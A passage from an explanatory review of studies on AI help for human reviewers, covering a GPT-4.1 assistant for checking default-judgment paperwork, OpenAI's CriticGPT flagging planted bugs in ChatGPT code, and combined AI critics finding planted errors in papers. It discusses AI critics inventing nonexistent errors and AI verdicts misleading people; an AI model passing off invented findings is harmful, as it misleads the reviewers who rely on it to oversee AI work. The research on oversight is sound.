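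People's accuracy didn't fall on the questions the model got wrong, but this doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues' results. People working alone got most of those questions wrong, so they had few right answers to give up.

### An assistant for court review

The most favourable result comes from a narrower task, checking requests for default judgments in debt cases. A court can grant a creditor this kind of judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but staff should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) examined 92 requests there and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had rejected none of these six for those defects.

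The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 and randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to 10 minutes per case. For each part of a requirement, such as whether the creditor stated the date of the last payment, the assistant answered "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passage it relied on. Software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the case file, and students could open the page it came from.

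Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time per requirement. Readers can also use the published figures for each requirement to estimate how well students told defective from sound paperwork.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 75% | 84% |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | 11% | 6% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 2.6 |

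Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The cases each group reviewed contained only 89 defects. Students with the assistant caught about eight more of these than students without it, and wrongly rejected about 68 fewer sound requirements. The time limit may have exaggerated the difference in defects caught, because students without the assistant were slower and the software marked any requirement a student had not reached as satisfied.

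These errors were in paperwork that creditors filed, not in another AI's answers, but the task is similar to checking an AI-written report against its sources. It was probably easier to help with than the tasks in the other studies. Each question was narrow and had a yes-or-no answer. The case file settled most of the questions, so a genuine quotation from it was usually strong evidence, whereas a genuine quotation from a website can still make a false claim. The assistant also saved students from searching through an average of 55 pages. It helped most clearly on requirements that involved searching several pages for a specific fact, such as the debt balance, where students' errors fell by 62%.

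The students saw a verdict and an explanation along with the quotations, the same combination that misled people in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The outcome probably differed because this assistant was right on about 93% of requirements, while the fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. At the rates in the fact-checking table, showing the reasoning and verdict gives higher accuracy than showing quotations alone if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some kinds of help worked better than quotations alone on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident.

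People have less room to improve on an assistant that is already accurate. The students and the assistant together were right about 94% of the time, only one percentage point more than the assistant alone, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was more than chance. The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. The students used the assistant for a single session, so their reliance on it could change over months of work. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

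### AI critics and invented errors

An assistant can also give the reviewer a list of suspected errors. In an early test, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

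CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could surely do better than the models.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so CriticGPT found most of the bugs and the contractors removed false alarms.

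Newer tests suggest that several AI critics together can find still more errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People working with such systems might therefore do best to look for missing information.

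The evidence is less clear on whether the critics need to be different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. One review by the model that produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so that model may simply have been the stronger reviewer.

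Neither experiment included human reviewers, and Litvak did not count false alarms. False alarms add up across AI critics, as they do across human reviewers, and someone still has to separate the real errors on the combined list from the invented ones.
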